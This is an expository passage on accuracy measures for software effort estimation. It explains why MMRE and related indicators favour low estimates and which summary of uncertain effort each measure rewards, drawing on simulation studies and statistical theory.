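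The same problem affects research on cost overruns. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error*, found that studies measuring size by actual cost report larger percentage overruns on larger projects, while studies measuring it by estimated cost report smaller overruns or no change. In the example above, overrun correlates at about +0.53 with actual effort and not at all with the estimate. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the imperfect correlation between estimated and actual cost, and conclude that these observational studies are not reliable evidence that size biases estimates. Controlled experiments, which they consider more robust, suggest that underestimation increases with size, but only for small tasks.

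Plotting MRE against the estimate can also introduce bias. If the estimates and actuals in the example were swapped, MRE would be unrelated to actual effort and would rise with the estimate. Predicted effort is still the better choice for a regression model, because the model estimates typical effort for a project of a given size and actual efforts scatter around that prediction. The choice is less clear for human estimates, which can be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the project.

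The 2003 result therefore gives some support to MMRE's defenders. On those five data sets, relative error seems to put projects of different sizes on a comparable scale, which absolute error does not. But an indicator can do this and still lead people to choose the wrong method, as *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002) had already found for MMRE.

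## Why does MMRE favour methods that predict too little?

An estimate that is too low can never have an MRE above 1, but an estimate that is too high can have an MRE of any size. A method that cannot predict which projects will turn out small can therefore improve its MMRE by estimating low. Miyazaki and colleagues pointed out in 1991 that measures based on MRE favour underestimation, and returned to the problem in 1994. Lo and Gao explained that the MRE of a low estimate is limited because effort cannot be negative. The lowest possible estimate is zero, which misses by 100% of the actual effort.

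### Equal errors with unequal scores

Shepperd and MacDonell illustrate the asymmetry with two projects:

| Project | Actual | Estimate | Residual | MRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | −90 | 900% |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The two estimates miss by the same number of hours and by the same factor of ten, yet the overestimate scores ten times worse.

For any one project, MRE still treats equal errors in either direction alike. The imbalance arises because the estimator has to choose a figure before knowing the actual effort. Suppose the two projects above looked identical beforehand, so that a method had to give both the same estimate:

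| Estimate for both projects | MRE, 10-hour project | MRE, 100-hour project | MMRE | MAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 45 hours |
| 55 hours | 4.50 | 0.45 | 2.48 | 45 hours |
| 100 hours | 9.00 | 0 | 4.50 | 45 hours |

All three estimates have the same MAR. The lowest has by far the best MMRE, although a company that relied on that estimate would plan 20 hours for 110 hours of work.

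A method that estimated zero hours for every project would have an MMRE of 1. Least squares did worse on the Belady and Lehman projects, where its MMRE was 1.42.

Pred(25) also favours methods that predict too little, though much less than MMRE does. An estimate of 1,000 hours counts as accurate if the project takes between 800 and 1,333 hours. The project can therefore overrun the estimate by up to a third but fall short of it by only a fifth.

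Miyazaki and colleagues proposed a balanced error, which is 900% for both projects in Shepperd and MacDonell's example. They also proposed an inverted version that divides by the larger of actual and estimate, which gives both projects an error of 90%. The inverted version keeps a single bad estimate from dominating the mean, but it makes very bad estimates hard to tell apart, since a tenfold miss has an error of 90% and a hundredfold miss has an error of 99%.

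The asymmetry does more damage when researchers use relative error to fit a model as well as to score it. Conte and colleagues had fitted formulas by minimizing the sum of squared relative errors. Lo and Gao warned that this produces formulas that systematically underestimate, because the fitting procedure lowers its total by turning costly overestimates into cheap underestimates. They proposed minimizing the sum of squared logarithms of the ratio instead:

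Σ (ln(ŷ / y))²

An estimate of double the actual effort then carries the same penalty as an estimate of half. For a formula of the form a × size^b, this is the same as the log-log regression described earlier, but Lo and Gao also applied it to straight-line formulas.

In practice, underestimates of software projects are more common than overestimates. Lo and Gao cite 1993 survey evidence of this and argue that fitting models to relative error would make the underestimation worse. Shepperd and MacDonell find it ironic that MMRE favours the over-optimism researchers observe in real estimates.

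### A worse model with a better score

In *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (working paper 2002, journal article 2003), Foss, Stensrud, Kitchenham and Myrtveit tested how much the asymmetry matters. They began with the log-log regression for the Finnish projects and lowered its intercept from 1.7 to 0.7 without changing the slope. Subtracting 1 on the log scale divides every estimate by about 2.7. For a project of 1,300 function points, the estimate falls from about 10,200 person-hours to about 3,700. MMRE nevertheless improved from 0.79 to 0.59.

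A few unusual projects probably don't explain this, because log-normal scatter gives almost the same figures. With the Finnish standard deviation of 0.79, the expected MMRE is 0.78 for the fitted model and 0.61 for the lowered one. About 90% of projects would take more effort than the lowered model estimated.

The bias may also help explain why log-log regression had the best MMRE on the Desharnais data, since more than half of its estimates were too low.

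### The simulation

With real data, nobody knows the true relationship between size and effort, so it is hard to prove that an indicator has chosen the wrong model. Foss and colleagues therefore generated artificial projects from a relationship they had chosen themselves:

ln(effort) = 3.03 + 0.943 × ln(FP) + u

Here FP is the number of function points and u is random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale. The average of u is minus half its variance, so the curve without u gives the mean effort for projects of a given size. Projects of 500 function points take about 7,300 hours on average, and about two thirds of them take between 3,300 and 11,100 hours.

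The researchers drew 1,000 samples of 30 projects each. They compared the true model with four false ones, numbered 12 to 15 in the paper, and counted how often the true model scored better on each indicator. The experiment tested the indicators without cross-validation.

False models that underestimate scored better on MMRE than the true model. On MMER, which divides by the estimate, false model 15 scored better than the true model in 740 of the 1,000 samples. MBRE ranked the wrong model first in one of the four comparisons. Three other indicators, all based on squared errors, ranked the true model first in all four. The failures of MMRE, MMER and MBRE are related to which estimate gets the best score on each indicator when effort is uncertain.

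### Three indicators that chose the true model

The simplest of the three is the standard deviation (SD) of the residuals:

SD = √( Σ (y − ŷ)² / (n − 1) )

This standard deviation measures the distance of each residual from zero, rather than from the mean as an ordinary one does. A method that is always 500 hours too low therefore gets a poor score, even though its errors do not vary. Its drawback, as with MAR, is that large projects dominate the result.

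The relative standard deviation (RSD) divides each residual by the project's size, x, in function points:

RSD = √( Σ ((y − ŷ) / x)² / (n − 1) )

It is an error in hours per function point. As Myrtveit and colleagues explain, the point of dividing by size is to avoid the problems of dividing by the actual effort. Size is known before the project starts and does not depend on how the work turns out. They justify the formula with a model in which effort follows a straight line and the scatter is proportional to size:

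y = α + βx + xε

Dividing by x leaves an error term, ε, with the same variance for small and large projects, and RSD estimates its standard deviation. This works only when size is the sole predictor and effort grows roughly in proportion to it. The simulation's exponent of 0.943 is close enough to 1 to meet the second condition.

The logarithmic standard deviation (LSD) works with the log-scale residual, e = ln(y) − ln(ŷ):

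LSD = √( Σ (e + s²/2)² / (n − 1) )

Here s² is the estimated variance of e. The true model predicts mean effort, which in a right-skewed distribution is higher than the median. Most projects therefore take less effort than the mean, and the log residuals average −s²/2 instead of zero. Adding s²/2 centres them on zero. Myrtveit and colleagues recommend LSD for comparing models of the form a × size^b, but warn that it may be inappropriate for straight-line models.

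If a project of 100 function points takes 1,000 hours against an estimate of 800, and one of 1,000 function points takes 10,000 hours against an estimate of 8,000, the larger project accounts for 99% of the sum of squares in SD. The two count equally in RSD, because each estimate is 2 hours per function point too low, and in LSD, because the ratio of actual to estimated effort is the same.

### How far the bias extends

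The simulated population also lets us calculate how wrong a model can be before MMRE rejects it. The table gives the expected scores when a false model multiplies all of the true model's estimates by a constant. SD and RSD are both proportional to the root-mean-square error, shown here as a share of the true model's estimate.

| False model's estimates | MMRE | Root-mean-square error | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
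| Double the true model's | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Equal to the true model's | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| A quarter | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.51 |

Halving every estimate from the true model improves the expected MMRE from 0.67 to 0.46, and the halved model would score better than the true one in more than 90% of samples of 30 projects. Even a model that estimates a quarter of the mean effort has a slightly better expected MMRE than the true model. A model that estimates too low scores worse than the true one only if its estimates are lower still. Collecting more projects would make the wrong choice more certain, because the wrong model has the better expected score.

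The true model comes first in the other two columns, but the columns differ on the false models. Root-mean-square error is lower for the halved estimates than for the doubled ones, because halved estimates miss by half of the mean effort and doubled estimates miss by all of it. LSD is the same for both. Choosing between SD and LSD therefore still requires a judgement about whether to measure errors in hours or in proportions.

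MMRE's bias also depends on how unpredictable the projects are. If the scatter had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the true model would have an expected MMRE of 0.17 and the halved model 0.48, so MMRE would correctly rank the true model first. It would still favour a model that estimated slightly low. MMRE is less misleading when estimates are accurate, but the Finnish projects were far less predictable than in this example.

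### What counts as the best model

The simulation is based on the premise that the best model is the one that predicts mean effort. There is a good practical argument for this. If a company estimates many projects at their mean, the overruns and underruns tend to cancel out, and the total budget is about right. If it estimates every project at half the mean, the total budget is only about half of what it needs.

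But the premise also favours some indicators. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so SD and RSD were likely to rank it best. LSD is even more closely tied to the test, since its correction term assumes the same log-normal scatter that the researchers used to generate the projects. Its success shows that it works as intended on such data, but is weak evidence that it would work as well on other data.

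When effort is right-skewed, the most likely effort is lower than the mean, and Jørgensen and colleagues argue that MMRE is a proper measure for estimates of the most likely effort. On this view, the simulation shows that MMRE is the wrong indicator for choosing a model of mean effort, not that it is useless. Few comparisons of prediction methods specify which kind of estimate the methods should produce.

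The win counts also depend on which false models the researchers chose. A count of 740 in 1,000 shows that MMER can fail badly, but not that it favours the wrong method in 74% of published comparisons. The rate in published comparisons depends on how the competing methods differ, which a test with four invented models cannot establish.

### From "does not" to "does not always"

The researchers became more cautious between the 2002 working paper and the 2003 journal version. The working paper's abstract says that MMRE "does not select the best model". It calls the consequences dramatic and says that 15 to 25 years of conclusions about prediction models are unreliable and may have misled the whole discipline. The journal abstract says that MMRE "does not always select the best model" and that the findings "cast some doubt" on studies that relied on it. Both versions recommend that researchers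 stop using MMRE to compare models and instead combine theoretical justification with other indicators. The journal version adds that there is no universal replacement.

The later, more cautious wording fits the evidence better. MMRE can correctly reject a model that estimates too high, and it can choose correctly between two models with similar bias. An old comparison is suspect mainly when one method estimated lower than the other and the projects were hard to predict. Even then, the winner may have been the better method, and checking this would require the original estimates. Myrtveit and Stensrud, who had both worked on the simulation, dropped that caution in their 2005 paper with Shepperd, which cited the simulation as having demonstrated that MMRE is an invalid measure for choosing between linear models.

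Researchers can guard against this problem by reporting the direction of errors separately. *Neural Network Models for Software Development Effort Estimation* (2016) avoids both MMRE and MMER because they are biased in opposite directions. It compares accuracy by MAR and uses the mean residual to show whether each model tends to underestimate (positive) or overestimate (negative). Foss and colleagues' lowered Finnish model would have had a large positive mean residual in such a study, revealing the underestimation that its MMRE concealed. The mean residual can still miss a bias that affects only small projects, because a few large projects can outweigh all the others.

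## Which estimate does each indicator reward, and is MMRE ever the right one?

The mean residual is a fair test of bias only for estimates of mean effort. When effort is right-skewed, the median and the most likely value both lie below the mean, so perfect estimates of either will have a positive mean residual. We therefore need to know what the estimator was trying to predict before we call an estimate too low. We also need to know this before we judge its accuracy, because different accuracy indicators have their best expected scores at different summaries of the possible outcomes, such as the mean or the median.

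Jørgensen, in *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, introduces the problem with a dice game. Someone repeatedly throws two fair dice and multiplies the numbers, and a player has to guess the product. The products have a mean of 12.25 and a median of 10, and the most frequent values are 6 and 12. If the player must give the same guess every time, the best guess depends on the indicator:

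| Indicator | Best guess |
|---|---|
| MMRE | 4 |
| MBRE | 8.8 |
| MAR | 10 |
| Mean squared error | 12.25 |
| MMER | 18 |

Every player knows the same thing about the dice, so no guess reflects more skill than another. But a player who always guesses 4 has an expected MMRE of 0.65, while a player who always guesses the mean has an expected MMRE of 1.34. Anyone who looked only at MMRE would think the first player was about twice as accurate.

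### How to find the best estimate

The general theory comes from statistics. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that it is not meaningful to ask for a forecast without specifying what kind, and then score it with an arbitrary error measure. Either the forecaster should know the measure in advance, or the person asking should name a summary of the possible outcomes, such as the mean, and use a measure that is consistent for it. A measure is consistent for a summary if a forecaster who honestly reports that summary gets the best expected score, whatever the distribution of outcomes.

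Suppose a forecaster knows the probability density f(y) of a project's effort and has to give a single estimate, ŷ. For squared error, the expected score is

E(y − ŷ)² = variance of y + (mean of y − ŷ)²

The estimate affects only the second term, which is zero when ŷ equals the mean.

For MAR, raising the estimate by one hour adds an hour of error if the project takes less effort than estimated, and removes an hour if it takes more. These effects balance when both outcomes are equally likely, so the best estimate is the median.

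MMRE works in the same way, except that each hour of error counts 1/y. The balance point is therefore the value of ŷ for which

∫ f(y)/y dy from 0 to ŷ = ∫ f(y)/y dy from ŷ to ∞

The estimate that minimizes expected MRE is the median of a distribution whose density is proportional to f(y)/y, where f is the probability density of actual effort y. An outcome of 100 hours then counts ten times as much as an equally likely outcome of 1,000 hours, which pulls the median down. Fitting a model to relative error has the same effect. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) shows that minimizing MMRE amounts to a weighted regression on absolute errors, so the projects with the least effort get the largest weights.

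MMER takes one more step, because the estimate is in the denominator and changing it alters how much every error counts. Gneiting's method is to rewrite the error as

|y − ŷ| / ŷ = y × |1/y − 1/ŷ|

This is an absolute error between reciprocals, weighted by y. Taking reciprocals reverses the order of the outcomes but leaves the same one in the middle, so the best estimate is the median of the density proportional to y × f(y), the value below which outcomes account for half of all the effort. In the dice game, the products of the 36 possible throws add up to 441. Products of 16 or less contribute 196 of this and products of 18 or less contribute 232, so the best estimate is 18.

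Squaring the relative error, as Conte and colleagues did to fit their formulas, lowers the best estimate further. Gneiting, crediting Park and Stefanski, gives the best estimate under this criterion as E(1/y) / E(1/y²). For log-normal effort with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, this estimate is 49% of the mean.

These results also matter outside software, because many businesses use absolute percentage error, the measure that software researchers call MRE. In three surveys of businesses published between 1995 and 2007, which Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

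### What the indicators reward when effort is log-normal

If effort is log-normal, multiplying or dividing its density by y produces another log-normal distribution with the same spread on the log scale. Dividing by y lowers the mean of the logarithm by σ², where σ is the standard deviation on the log scale, and multiplying by y raises it by σ². As a share of mean effort, the best estimates are therefore:

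- exp(−1.5σ²) for MMRE
- exp(−0.5σ²) for MAR and MBRE
- 1 for squared error
- exp(0.5σ²) for MMER

If effort follows a log-normal distribution, the estimate that minimizes MMRE is the mode, the single most likely effort. Stephan Kolassa noted this in 2016, according to R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019). For the same distribution, the median minimizes MAR and MBRE.

The next table gives the expected scores of four forecasters who all know the distribution perfectly but report different summaries of it. It sets mean effort to 1 and σ to 0.6, the value used in *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE*.

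| Estimate | MMRE | MAR | MBRE | Root-mean-square error | MMER | Pred(25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (mode) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 29% |
| 0.84 (median) | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 33% |
| 1.00 (mean) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 31% |
| 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 27% |

The false models in the simulation happened to lie close to these estimates, which explains the pattern of wrong choices. Model 12 predicted 0.59 of the true mean, almost exactly what MMRE rewards. Model 15 predicted between about 1.11 and 1.22 of the true mean, close to the 1.20 that MMER rewards, and it beat the true model on MMER in most samples. Model 13 predicted between about 0.85 and 0.91. It is the only one of the three that is closer to the median than the true model is, which fits with MBRE leading to a single wrong choice. The indicators based on squared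 error led to the correct choice every time because the researchers had defined the true model as the one that predicts the mean.

For a project of 1,300 function points, the Finnish regression curve gives 10,200 person-hours. This is an estimate of the median, because the curve was fitted to logarithms. With the Finnish σ of 0.79, the best estimate for the same project is about 5,500 hours under MMRE, 13,900 under squared error and 19,000 under MMER.

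The table also shows that estimators can't expect to meet the usual MMRE threshold of 0.25 on data like these. Even someone who knows the distribution exactly and deliberately estimates low has an expected MMRE of at least 0.45. An expected MMRE of 0.25 would require a σ of about 0.32 or less.

The choice of indicator, like MMRE's bias, matters much less when projects are predictable. With a σ of 0.2, the best estimates range only from 94% of the mean for MMRE to 102% for MMER. This may be one reason results from other fields look reassuring. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* describes a large empirical study that found only small discrepancies between the common error measures. Indicators should also agree when one method uses much better information than the others. Neither condition is safe to assume for software projects, where scatter is wide and the methods being compared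 often use the same few facts.

### MAR rewards low estimates too

Critics of MMRE often recommend MAR as an unbiased alternative. MAR penalises a 100-hour overestimate and a 100-hour underestimate equally, but it rewards estimating the median, which is below the mean when effort is right-skewed. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* makes the general point that the best forecasts under absolute and squared error are the same only for symmetric distributions, and that the best forecast under percentage error differs from both. Standardised accuracy, which rescales MAR, also rewards the median.

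In an extreme example, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a very volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The statistician knew how the values arose and forecast the true mean for each day, the optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error, by 0.96 to 0.97, and won easily on percentage error. The optimist won on error relative to the forecast, which corresponds to MMER. The statistician came first only on squared error, but could have cut the absolute error to 0.86 by forecasting the median, which in this case was less than half the mean.

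Software effort is much less skewed than these asset values, so MAR's bias toward low estimates is milder. In the log-normal example, reporting the median instead of the mean improves the expected MAR from 0.47 to 0.45, a difference that could easily go undetected in a data set of 40 projects. Compared with reporting the mean, reporting the mode worsens MAR but improves MMRE by about a third. MAR is therefore a much safer choice than MMRE for selecting a method that will set budgets, but it is not neutral. A company that budgeted every project at its median would, on average, set aside 16% less than it needed with a σ of 0.6, and 27% less with the Finnish σ.

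This affects comparisons between prediction methods. Ordinary least squares estimates the mean, while log-log regression, converted back to hours, estimates the median. Even if both methods captured the distribution perfectly, log-log regression would score better on MMRE and MAR, and least squares would score better on squared error. Neither result would be evidence that one method had made better use of the data. A researcher can avoid this problem by converting the estimates to the same summary statistic before scoring them. For log-normal effort, multiplying the median by exp(0.5σ²) gives the mean.

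### Balanced errors and the log accuracy ratio

MBRE is not a weighted absolute error, so it needs a different argument. If r = ln(y/ŷ) is the error on the log scale, the balanced relative error of a project is

e^|r| − 1

MBRE depends only on the size of r, not its sign. Gneiting cites a theorem by Granger that if a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, and the penalty depends only on the size of the error and is smallest at zero, the best forecast is the centre of the distribution. The logarithm of log-normal effort has such a distribution, so MBRE rewards the median.

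This result depends on the logarithms of effort being symmetric. Suppose a project is equally likely to take 50, 100 or 800 hours. The median is 100, but the best estimate under MBRE is about 163. In the dice game, where the logarithms are skewed the other way, the best estimate is 8.8 and the median is 10. MBRE rewards a familiar summary only when effort is close to log-normal, whereas MAR rewards the median of any distribution.

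Lo and Gao's objection that one very bad estimate can dominate MBRE also still applies. A hundredfold miss counts 99 times as much as a twofold miss, so a single project with a data-entry error could decide which method scores best. In its favour, MBRE has no units and cannot reward a method simply for estimating at half the median.

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, proposes replacing relative error with the logarithm of the accuracy ratio:

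ln(ŷ / y)

Squaring and adding these values gives the criterion that Lo and Gao had already proposed for software effort. On this criterion, a hundredfold miss still counts 44 times as much as a twofold miss, but that is less than half the figure for MBRE.

Tofallis proves that a regression model fitted by minimising squared error on the log scale predicts the geometric mean. The best value of ln(ŷ) is the mean of ln(y), and converting that back to hours gives the geometric mean. The geometric mean equals the median when effort is log-normal. No comparably simple result exists for models fitted to MMRE.

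Tofallis also ran simulations in which the scatter was proportional to the size of the outcome, and found that the log ratio was far better than MMRE at selecting the right model. Those conditions suit the log ratio particularly well, but software effort resembles them closely enough for the result to be relevant. The log ratio's main drawback for budgeting is that, like MAR, it rewards an estimate below the mean.

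Statisticians also defend the log scale for a different reason. *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* (Hodson, 2022) argues that neither measure is inherently better, and that researchers should choose the one that suits the distribution of the errors. Squared error identifies the most probable model when errors are normal, and absolute error does so when they follow the more peaked Laplace distribution. For log-normal data such as river flow, Hodson suggests taking logarithms before using squared error.

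Hodson looks for the model that best explains the data, while Gneiting asks which forecast someone needs. The two approaches are compatible if a researcher fits the model on the log scale and then calculates the mean, median or any other summary from the fitted distribution. The second step is easy to forget because software usually just converts the logarithms back, which gives a median rather than a mean.

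Averages of log ratios are hard to interpret, so Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, introduced the median symmetric accuracy, which converts the result back into a percentage:

ζ = exp(median of |ln(ŷ / y)|) − 1

If half of a method's estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of the actual effort, ζ is 0.5, or 50%.

### The case for MMRE

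Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) base their defence of MMRE on this theory. They find MMRE proper for estimates of the most likely effort, but not of the median or mean, provided that effort is approximately log-normal. They consider that assumption reasonable in many software settings.

The defence matters in practice because people often ask professionals for the most likely effort. Jørgensen uses a hypothetical project with log-normal effort, where the mode is 162 hours, the median 209 and the mean 236. Suppose one professional correctly reports the mode and another correctly reports the mean. On MAR, the first has an expected error of about 99 hours and the second about 93. If the client had asked for the most likely effort, the first professional would have answered the question but received the worse MAR score. On MMRE, the first professional would score better, with 0.38 against 0.51.

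The link between MMRE and the mode depends heavily on the log-normal assumption. In the dice game, MMRE rewards a guess of 4, although 6 and 12 are the most frequent products. The gamma distribution is another common model for right-skewed data. With the same mean and standard deviation as the log-normal example above, its mode is about 0.57 of the mean, but MMRE rewards an estimate of about 0.43 of the mean. Data sets of a few dozen projects are rarely large enough to distinguish the two distributions.

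Jørgensen took a less favourable view before the 2022 paper. *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* (Jørgensen, 2019) lists the estimates that match various error measures and describes the one that matches MRE as "not connected to any intuitive or commonly used interpretation". That is true for distributions in general. The 2022 paper gave the value a familiar name by assuming a log-normal distribution.

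Replacing MMRE with a better indicator for the mode is difficult. Gneiting did not know whether any measure is consistent for the mode across all distributions, and statisticians have since proved that none is. The closest substitute counts estimates that fall within a small, fixed number of hours of the actual effort. On this basis, Jørgensen matches measures like Pred(25) with the most likely effort. But Pred(25) uses a percentage window, which widens with the estimate or the actual effort. Gneiting points out that such a window is fixed on the log scale, so the best estimate depends on the distribution of the logarithm of effort. For log-normal effort with a σ of 0.6, the estimate that maximizes Pred(25) is about 0.81 of the mean, which is just below the median and far above the mode.

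"Most likely" is also ambiguous, because closeness to the estimate can be measured in hours or as a percentage. In Jørgensen's hypothetical project, the actual effort has about a 17% chance of falling within 20 hours of the estimate if the estimate is the mode, and 15% if it is the median. The chance of falling within 10% of the estimate is about 14% for the mode and 16% for the median. A professional who thinks of accuracy in percentages could therefore reasonably give the median, 209 hours, as the most likely effort. MMRE would then be the wrong indicator, even though the client had asked for the mode.

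Most likely values are also misleading when someone adds them up. Suppose a project consists of 100 independent tasks, each with a mean of 10 hours and a σ of 0.6. The most likely effort for each task is 5.8 hours, which gives a total of 583. The project's expected effort is 1,000 hours, with a standard deviation of only about 66. Every task estimate is a perfect estimate of the mode, and MMRE would give them the best possible expected score, but the total is hopelessly low. Means do add up correctly. PERT, a widely used planning method, therefore asks developers for a minimum, most likely and maximum effort, and uses them to approximate the mean:

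mean effort ≈ (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

MMRE is defensible for judging estimates of the most likely effort for individual projects, provided that effort is approximately log-normally distributed and nobody will use the estimates as budgets without adjusting them. Most published comparisons include regression models, which usually predict mean or median effort instead.

### When one direction of error costs more

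Another possible defence of MMRE is that its preference for low estimates might match someone's interests. If an hour of overestimation costs more than an hour of underestimation, the best estimate is below the median. The theory makes this exact. When each hour of underestimation costs u and each hour of overestimation costs v, the best estimate is the effort that the project has a probability of

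u / (u + v)

of not exceeding. If underestimates cost three times as much per hour, this probability is 75%, and with a σ of 0.6 the best estimate is 1.25 times the mean. If overestimates cost three times as much, it is 0.56 of the mean.

The estimate that MMRE rewards in this example has only a 27% chance of being enough. Choosing it makes sense for a company that loses about 2.6 times as much from an hour of overestimation as from an hour of underestimation. With the Finnish σ the ratio would be about 3.7. MMRE therefore implies a view about costs that changes with the unpredictability of the projects, and no one chooses a ratio of costs for that reason. A company that knows its costs would do better to put them into the indicator directly:

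cost = u × (y − ŷ) if the estimate is too low, and v × (ŷ − y) if it is too high

The costs vary between organizations and even within them. Jørgensen stresses that the software industry's goals depend on the application, the client and the person's role. One project manager told him that an overestimate of 20% was much more accurate than an underestimate of 20%, because the manager could easily have used up the extra hours. When another company rewarded project leaders for accurate estimates, they estimated higher and spent any leftover effort improving the product, and productivity fell.

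Jørgensen recommends designing the measure around its purpose. A company that wants to track serious overruns might count projects that exceed their estimates by more than 30% and by more than 500 hours, after adjusting for changes in what the team delivered. This measure would be useless for comparing research papers, but it would suit the company's purpose better than MMRE or MAR.

### Can an evaluator tell which estimate someone intended?

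All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what an estimate represents, but professionals often don't say. For this reason, Jørgensen doubts that surveys of estimation accuracy, including his own, are useful. An overrun of 30% may cause serious trouble if the estimate was the budget, but not if it was the most likely effort and the manager had added a large enough buffer. Teams using agile methods, which deliver software in short increments, may instead be estimating how much work will fit into the next increment.

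The intended summary is easier to identify for a formal model, because researchers can usually infer it from the fitting procedure. They can still overlook the difference. Jørgensen observes that least-squares regression gives heavy weight to projects with unusually high effort, so it tends to produce higher estimates than an analogy method that weights similar projects equally. He concludes that this may give regression a slight advantage on MRE-based measures, but his premises imply the opposite, because these measures penalize high estimates more than low ones.

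For some versions of analogy, it is less clear whether the estimate represents the mean, the median or the mode. The average effort of a large group of similar projects approximates the mean, and the middle value approximates the median. Jørgensen equates the effort of the single closest project with the most likely effort, but this is doubtful because one past project is closer to a random draw from the distribution than to its mode. Its effort will exceed the median about half the time.

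For human estimates, Jørgensen suggests using the instructions and the purpose of the estimate to make an educated guess at its type, and evaluating different types separately where possible. Asking for the most likely effort helps but does not guarantee that people will provide it. Some may try to minimize their error in hours without thinking about probabilities.

An evaluator cannot tell from the actual efforts alone which kind of estimate a company's staff were giving. With a σ of 0.6, about 73% of projects would overrun perfect estimates of the most likely effort, while half would overrun perfect estimates of the median. If 73% of a company's projects overran, its staff may have estimated the most likely effort correctly, or they may have been trying to estimate the median and been too optimistic.

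The usual measure of bias, the average of (y − ŷ)/y, is not zero for perfect estimates of either the mean or the median in Jørgensen's hypothetical project. It is zero for estimates of about 185 hours, and it makes perfect estimates of the mean look 28% too high. Dividing by the estimate instead gives an expected value of zero for perfect estimates of the mean. For perfect estimates of the median, the median of the log ratio is zero. Jørgensen knows of no practical way to measure bias for estimates of the mode, because an evaluator would have to know how often actual effort should fall below the mode.

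### Asking for probabilities

An evaluator can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking for probabilities. A client might ask for the effort with an 85% chance of being enough, or for a range with a 90% chance of including the actual effort. To judge the answers, Jørgensen proposes that the error measure should match the type of single estimate requested, and that ranges should be both calibrated and informative. A 90% range is calibrated if it includes the actual effort 90% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone could achieve it by giving the same very wide range for every project.

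Jørgensen illustrates the principles with data from 28 professionals who estimated the most likely effort of 30 completed maintenance tasks. The first principle affects how the professionals rank. One participant was within 25% on 10 tasks, one fewer than the best participant, but had the largest mean absolute error of the group. Jørgensen concludes that it would be misleading to say who was more accurate without saying what the estimates were meant to minimize. He treated Pred(25) as the measure that matches most likely effort, which is questionable for the reasons given above.

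The published results also contain an apparent error. They list one group's median symmetric error ζ as 0.22, which would put about half of its estimates within 22% of the actual effort, but only 26% of them are within 25% (Pred(25)). The ζ values make sense if they are base-10 logarithms that were never converted back to percentages. Ten participants have a value of exactly 0.30, the logarithm of 2, which would mean a typical error of a factor of two. On that reading, the ranking of participants stays the same, but the errors are far larger than printed.

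For the ranges, one group gave 90% intervals directly. The other group stated the probability that the actual effort would be between half and double their estimate, and Jørgensen converted these answers into 90% intervals by assuming that effort was log-normally distributed. The direct intervals included the actual effort only 66% of the time, while the converted intervals were wider and included it 88% of the time. Neither group could tell the more uncertain tasks from the less uncertain ones.

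Jørgensen uses the continuous ranked probability score to combine calibration and informativeness in one number. It compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual effort, and its expected value is best when the prediction matches the true distribution. Evaluators using it do not have to guess whether the estimator meant the mean, median or mode. The group with the converted intervals scored better on average, 3.92 against 4.28 (lower is better).

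## How often does a single data set pick a different winner?

An expected score is an average over an unlimited supply of projects, but a published comparison usually uses a few dozen. A method with the better expected score can therefore lose on a particular data set. Myrtveit and colleagues used a simulation to measure how often this happens. They treated the usual research procedure (one data set, cross-validation and an accuracy indicator) as a measuring instrument that identifies the better method.

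A procedure for comparing prediction methods is reliable if it keeps choosing the same method on new samples from the same population, and valid if that method really is the better one. The paper illustrates the difference with a firmly anchored rifle, which is unreliable if its shots scatter widely around the target, and reliable but not valid if they land close together away from the centre. In the earlier example, MMRE preferred the halved estimates in more than 90% of samples, so it was quite reliable there but consistently wrong.

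### A thousand samples from one population

A researcher with one real data set gets one winner and cannot see how often a different sample would have changed it. Myrtveit and colleagues therefore invented a population of projects that resembled the Finnish data:

effort = 5.47 × size^1.05 × e^u

The random term u has a standard deviation of 0.79. As in the simulation by Foss and colleagues, the curve without u gives mean effort. Each sample contained 40 projects, with sizes spread evenly over the Finnish range.

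The researchers drew 1,000 samples. On each, they used leave-one-out cross-validation to compare log-log regression, converted back to hours, with estimation by analogy, which used size as the only measure of similarity. They chose how many projects analogy should average by trying every possible number and keeping the one that scored best on the same indicator they then used to compare the methods.

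| Indicator | More frequent winner | Share of samples won |
|---|---|---|
| MMRE | Analogy | 99.4% |
| MMER | Regression | 97.2% |
| MBRE | Regression | 91.9% |
| MAR | Regression | 84.6% |
| Inverted balanced error | Regression | about 69% |

The inverted balanced error is the estimation error divided by the larger of the actual and estimated effort. With 1,000 samples, the percentages are accurate to within about two or three points, so chance in the simulation cannot explain the differences between most rows.

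### The indicator, the sample and the tuning

Myrtveit and colleagues attribute disagreement between studies to the choice of indicator, the sample, and the criterion used to tune the analogy method. They do not say which matters most, but their figures allow a rough comparison of the first two.

The choice of indicator can matter far more than the choice of sample. Suppose two teams each collect 40 projects from this population. If both use MAR, they will name different winners about 26% of the time. The figure is 15% if both use MBRE and 43% if both use the inverted balanced error. If one team uses MMRE and the other uses MMER, they will disagree about 97% of the time.

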